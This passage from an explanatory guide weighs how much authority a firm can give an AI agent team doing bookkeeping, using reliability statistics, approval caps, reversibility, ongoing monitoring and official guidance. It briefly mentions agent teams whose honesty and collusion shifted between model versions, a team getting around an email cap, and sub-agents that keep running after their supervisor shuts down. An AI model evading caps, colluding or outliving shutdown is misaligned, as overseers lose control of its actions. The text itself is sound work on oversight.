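The escape rate is a share of errors, so the owner multiplies it by the number of errors the agents make, not by the number of invoices. Using the upper bound instead of the measured rate guards against a test that caught more errors than usual by luck. A larger test can lower this bound, which is 14% if none of 20 planted errors escape and 3% if none of 100 do.

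Suppose the owner has made two fixes that the earlier tests suggested. The review agent now refers doubtful entries instead of editing them, and software compares each invoice's currency with the purchase order's. The evaluator then plants 100 new errors of each type. All figures here are invented.

| Error | Made per month | Escaped, of 100 planted | Upper bound | Bound after doubling | Loss per error | Monthly loss |
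|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines don't match total | 1 | 2 | 6% | 12% | $50 | $6 |
| Wrong currency | 4 | 0 | 3% | 6% | $200 | $48 |
| Duplicate invoice | 3 | 30 | 38% | 76% | $400 | $912 |
| Wrong period | 12 | 86 | 91% | 100% | $150 | $1,800 |

The doubling is a safety factor. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a failure rate measured in a simulation by a factor that is larger the less the simulation resembles the real job. They don't give a specific value. This owner chose two because natural errors may be harder to catch than planted ones.

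All the wrong-period errors come from the 100 or so invoices a month that cover a period, such as those for rent and insurance, so the owner compares these separately from the 900 ordinary ones.

| Monthly cost | Ordinary invoices | Invoices covering a period |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper's time | $3,000 | $800 |
| Bookkeeper's errors | $700 | $600 |
| **Present total** | **$3,700** | **$1,400** |
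| Model fees | $500 | $100 |
| Referrals, audits and retests | $1,100 | $200 |
| Team's errors | $966 | $1,800 |
| **Team total** | **$2,566** | **$2,100** |

The team would save $1,134 a month on ordinary invoices and lose $700 on the others. It would leave at most about 2.6 of the 900 ordinary invoices wrong, or 2.9 per 1,000, which is within the limit of 5 per 1,000. The owner should do the same calculation for the single-agent baseline and use the single agent if it is cheaper and meets the limits. Suppose the single agent costs $2,900 for ordinary invoices because it misses more duplicates.

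Parallel running checks the estimate. If it shows six wrong ordinary invoices a month, the owner should find out why before going further. Reid and colleagues likewise recommend investigating any discrepancy between one stage of testing and the next.

### Serious failures and the verdict

At $1,134 a month, the firm would need more than four years of savings to cover one $60,000 fraud, and it might not survive that long. The owner therefore checks separately, for each task, whether the team could cause a serious failure and, if so, whether the evidence shows that such failures are rare enough.

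The owner can remove most of the danger from ordinary invoices by requiring a person to approve any invoice from a new supplier, any change of bank details, and any draft that would take a supplier's monthly total above $5,000. The harness would hold these back until they were approved, and the owner would still release every payment. A single fraudulent invoice from a known supplier could then cost the firm at most $5,000, which does not exceed the limit for a serious failure. Several frauds at once still could, so the team also has to pass the planted-fraud test and the simulated quarters again after the repairs.

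If it does, the verdict is as follows.

| Task | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and coding ordinary invoices | Hand over | 14 or more errors made per month, instead of 8 |
| Invoices covering a period | Keep | At most 4 of 100 planted errors escape, instead of 86 |
| New suppliers and changed bank details | Keep | A check outside the team, such as a call to a known number |
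| Payments, tax returns and profit figures for the bank | Keep | Years of evidence, or a way to undo a mistake |

The escape rate for wrong periods matters most. On cost alone, the team would be worth using for those invoices if the upper bound on that rate fell to about 31%. But the reliability claim allows only 5 wrong invoices per 1,000 overall, and ordinary invoices already account for more than half of those. To meet that limit, the bound would have to fall below 10%, which means no more than 4 of 100 planted errors could escape. Attaching the lease to each rent invoice might achieve that, and the evaluator could test this in a few days.

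No such quick test exists for the last row of the table.

### What testing cannot show

The bound of about 3/*n* for an audit that finds no errors has a counterpart for time. If serious failures occur at a constant rate λ and none occurs in a time *T*, the highest rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is

λ = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

Three months without a serious failure show only that the rate is below about one a month. To claim a rate below one in ten years, the firm would need thirty years without a serious failure, or about 47 years with only one.

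Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They ask what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a system has run for a time *T* without failing. By their formula, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* is

*R*(*t*) = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

The system therefore has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without a failure. After three clean months, the bookkeeping team would have one chance in five of getting through another year. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer would have to watch a system run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of lasting another billion.

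Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose testers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a worse fault, and the only way to be sure it hasn't is to run the system for a long time again.

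Testing each part and calculating the reliability of the whole would avoid the wait, but somebody would have to show that the parts fail independently. If a payment goes wrong only when two agents both fail, and each fails once in 1,000 invoices, independent failures would produce one bad payment in a million. Independence is hard to show because joint failures are the rare events that take too long to observe. Littlewood and Strigini add that even separately built programs fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for every program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, say that using several different programs clearly improves reliability, but that researchers disagree about how much.

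A good record on earlier projects helps less than one might expect. If a supplier has set up eight agent teams and all eight met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior opinion, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives the ninth team a 90% chance of meeting its target. Even that figure assumes the ninth job resembles the others.

### Thirty years in three months

If the firm runs 120 copies of the team for three months, it can count this as thirty years of experience only for failures that happen independently in each copy and as often in the first month as in the tenth year. Failures in agent teams fit neither condition well.

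All the copies have the same model and instructions. If the model accepts a certain kind of forged invoice, every copy that receives one will probably accept it, and if no copy receives one, none of the 120 records will show the weakness. With a correlation of only 0.1 between copies, by the formula for effective sample size, they provide about as much evidence as nine independent teams, or a little over two years of experience. Giving each copy different invoices and frauds would help, but it would not remove a weakness that the test designers didn't think of.

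None of the copies would be more than three months old, either, so the firm would miss slow failures such as a false tax rule that enters the notes in January and spoils the annual return. It would learn a lot about how often teams fail early on, but nothing about what happens in the second year. To study that, it needs fewer, longer runs.

### How a firm can manage with less proof

These arguments apply when the firm has only the team's own reliability to prevent a disaster. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on the software so heavily. They cite British nuclear guidelines, under which a safety analysis could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

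For the bookkeeping firm, the separate mechanism is the owner, who releases the payments. Suppose the firm wants less than one fraud loss in ten years, and the owner stops nine out of ten fraudulent drafts. The team must then produce less than one fraudulent draft a year, and showing that takes three years without one, instead of thirty. The nine-out-of-ten estimate is the weak point, because it comes from planted examples, and frauds good enough to fool the agents are likely to fool the owner too. If the owner stops only half of those, the firm needs fifteen years without a fraudulent draft.

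Reversibility also makes reliability easier to measure, because the firm can let some mistakes happen, count them and undo them. It can test a limit of 5 wrong entries in 1,000 within months, without waiting for a disaster. The owner should therefore look for ways to make an action reversible, such as delaying outgoing emails by a day, before paying for more tests of it.

Prior evidence can also shorten the wait. In a simple Bayesian calculation, prior evidence counts as *b* years without failure, and the upper bound becomes 3/(*b* + *T*). Choosing *b* is the hard part. Ten clean simulated quarters cover two and a half simulated years, but an owner who thinks a simulated year is worth a fifth of a real one should count them as six months. At that rate, replacing 27 real years would take 540 clean simulated quarters. Littlewood and Strigini also find that combining sources of evidence raises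 confidence, but not dramatically unless the observer was nearly convinced already.

Caps and reversibility are therefore the stronger part of the reply, because they lower the reliability that the firm has to prove. Prior evidence only adds to the proof, and it is easy to exaggerate how much it adds. However, a capped team does less, and the owner has to keep releasing payments by hand.

### Changes that void the evidence

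Every figure in the decision describes one team doing one kind of work. Reid and colleagues warn that changing a prompt's wording or adding a tool in effect gives the evaluator a different agent to test. Repeating a year of tests after each edit is impractical, so the firm could retest only what the change may have affected.

| Change | Why old results may not apply | Retest before restoring authority |
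|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every rate may differ, including the overlap between reviewers' errors | All seeded tests, the simulated quarters and a month of parallel running |
| Reworded prompt | One agent may hand over different information | Planted errors and clean runs through the whole team |
| New tool or permission | The team can cause new kinds of harm | Tests of the permission itself, then a capped pilot |
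| New kind of invoice, or much higher volume | The sample no longer represents the work | Planted errors of the new kind, and a simulated busy month |
| Agent added or removed | Handovers and checks have changed | Errors planted in messages, and a new comparison with the single agent |

A new model needs the full retest however well it scores, because honesty and collusion changed sharply between versions in the vending-machine trials. The firm should ask its provider for a fixed version and run the same 50 old invoices through the team every week to catch unannounced changes. Reid and colleagues advise recalibrating a judge, such as the model that checks the team's claims, against human judgments whenever the tasks, the team's layout or any of the models change.

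Small changes can also add up. After ten prompt edits, each with a short test, the current version of the team may never have been tested over a whole quarter. Repeating the simulated quarters at least once a year would be sensible, even if no single change requires it.

### Measures to keep after the handover

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that human oversight can fail long before any visible error gets through. Reviewers who face too many requests approve them by reflex. The report suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking measures such as how long requests wait, how long reviewers look at them and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow or pause the less important agents.

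The bookkeeping firm could keep the following measures running. The seeded tests take place on a copy of its systems.

| Measure | Reading that withdraws authority |
|---|---|
| Random check of 100 closed entries a month | 2 or more wrong |
| 20 planted duplicates a month | 11 or more escape |
| Planted wrong proposals sent to the owner | The owner catches fewer than 9 in 10 |
| Referrals to the owner | More than 50 in a month, or fewer than 10 |
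| Attempts to get around a cap or permission | 1 |
| Serious failures | 1 |

A team with an error rate of 0.29% would set off the first alarm by chance about once in 28 months. If its error rate rose to 3%, the alarm would have an 80% chance of going off in the first month. A rise to 1%, twice the permitted rate, would take about four months to detect on average. The alarm based on planted duplicates detects a weakened reviewer faster. If the escape rate for duplicates rose from 30% to 60%, that alarm would have a 75% chance of going off in the first month.

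The lower limit on referrals is there because a sudden silence may mean that the agents have started guessing.

An operator can withdraw some of a team's authority without shutting it down. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, bases the response to a failure on whether the damage is reversible. Software may reassign a failed task that is reversible, but failure in a critical, irreversible task should lead to immediate termination or a decision by a person. The first four readings could return the bookkeeping team to acting with approval, and the last two should stop it.

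Stopping a team takes some preparation. The Australian report points out that when a supervising agent shuts down, the agents it created may keep running with nobody in charge. The shutdown signal therefore has to reach every agent, and each should have a time limit in case the signal fails. The bookkeeper must also be able to take the work back. The report recommends leaving a share of decisions to people so that they keep their skills, and in this firm those decisions are the invoices covering a period. The bookkeeper could also process 50 ordinary invoices a month to keep the comparison with the team up to date.

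### What the official guidance leaves open

Tomašev and colleagues give the most detailed account of how to decide how much to delegate. They consider how critical a task is, how easy its result is to verify, and whether it is reversible. If nobody can verify the result precisely, they would split the task into smaller ones until somebody can. For example, "Close the May books" would become several tasks, including matching the bank statement and listing unpaid invoices. Splitting makes checking easier, but each split adds a handover, and errors get through at handovers.

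Tomašev and colleagues also propose graduated authority. Agents that have not yet earned trust would face limits on transaction value and compulsory oversight, and an agent would automatically lose access if its record worsened. They note that an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. A bookkeeping team that has processed stationery invoices without errors for a year has therefore not earned authority over leases. They call trust a private threshold that each delegator sets according to the context, and they suggest no number for it.

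In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues describe four stages: simplified simulations, realistic tests in isolation, limited pilots, and full deployment with monitoring. They warn that the extra human help in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once that help is reduced. The guide does not cover how to decide what risk is acceptable, so it gives no failure rate at which a team may move to the next stage.

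In an August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues extend the analysis to agents from different organizations, which matters to the bookkeeping firm once its suppliers use agents too. They offer a range of possible controls for each kind of failure and leave the deploying organization to decide which to adopt and whether to deploy at all. They also list the lack of standards for evaluating multi-agent systems as an open problem. According to the report, many agent systems never get past the experimental phase because risk assessors won't approve behavior they can't characterize. Companies usually respond by narrowing what the agents may do. Reid and colleagues consider treating an agent more like an apprentice, who earns trust through a growing record, but they note that nobody can hold an AI answerable the way they could an apprentice.

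The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several projects on agents, most of them about security. Some have "super intelligence" in their titles because a September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt an existing catalog of security controls to five uses, including multi-agent systems. As of October 2026, the project page had an outline only for predictive AI. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and research on how agents prove their identity, but it sets no reliability thresholds.

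NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes closer to addressing when to withdraw authority. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but it says they may also apply to companies that deploy them. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. If the bookkeeping team gets around its email cap by sending invoices, the firm should fix and test the cap before restarting the team, not just tell the agents to stop.

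Older safety fields set numerical reliability limits, such as the nuclear limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, but they have had trouble applying them to software. Littlewood and Strigini quote the certification guidance for airliner software, which declined to set a numerical requirement for software errors because no available method could show with enough confidence that software met one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but notes that it is hard to demonstrate very high reliability that way. A firm that wants a number for its own agents has to choose one it can feasibly test, then limit the team's powers until that level of reliability is acceptable.
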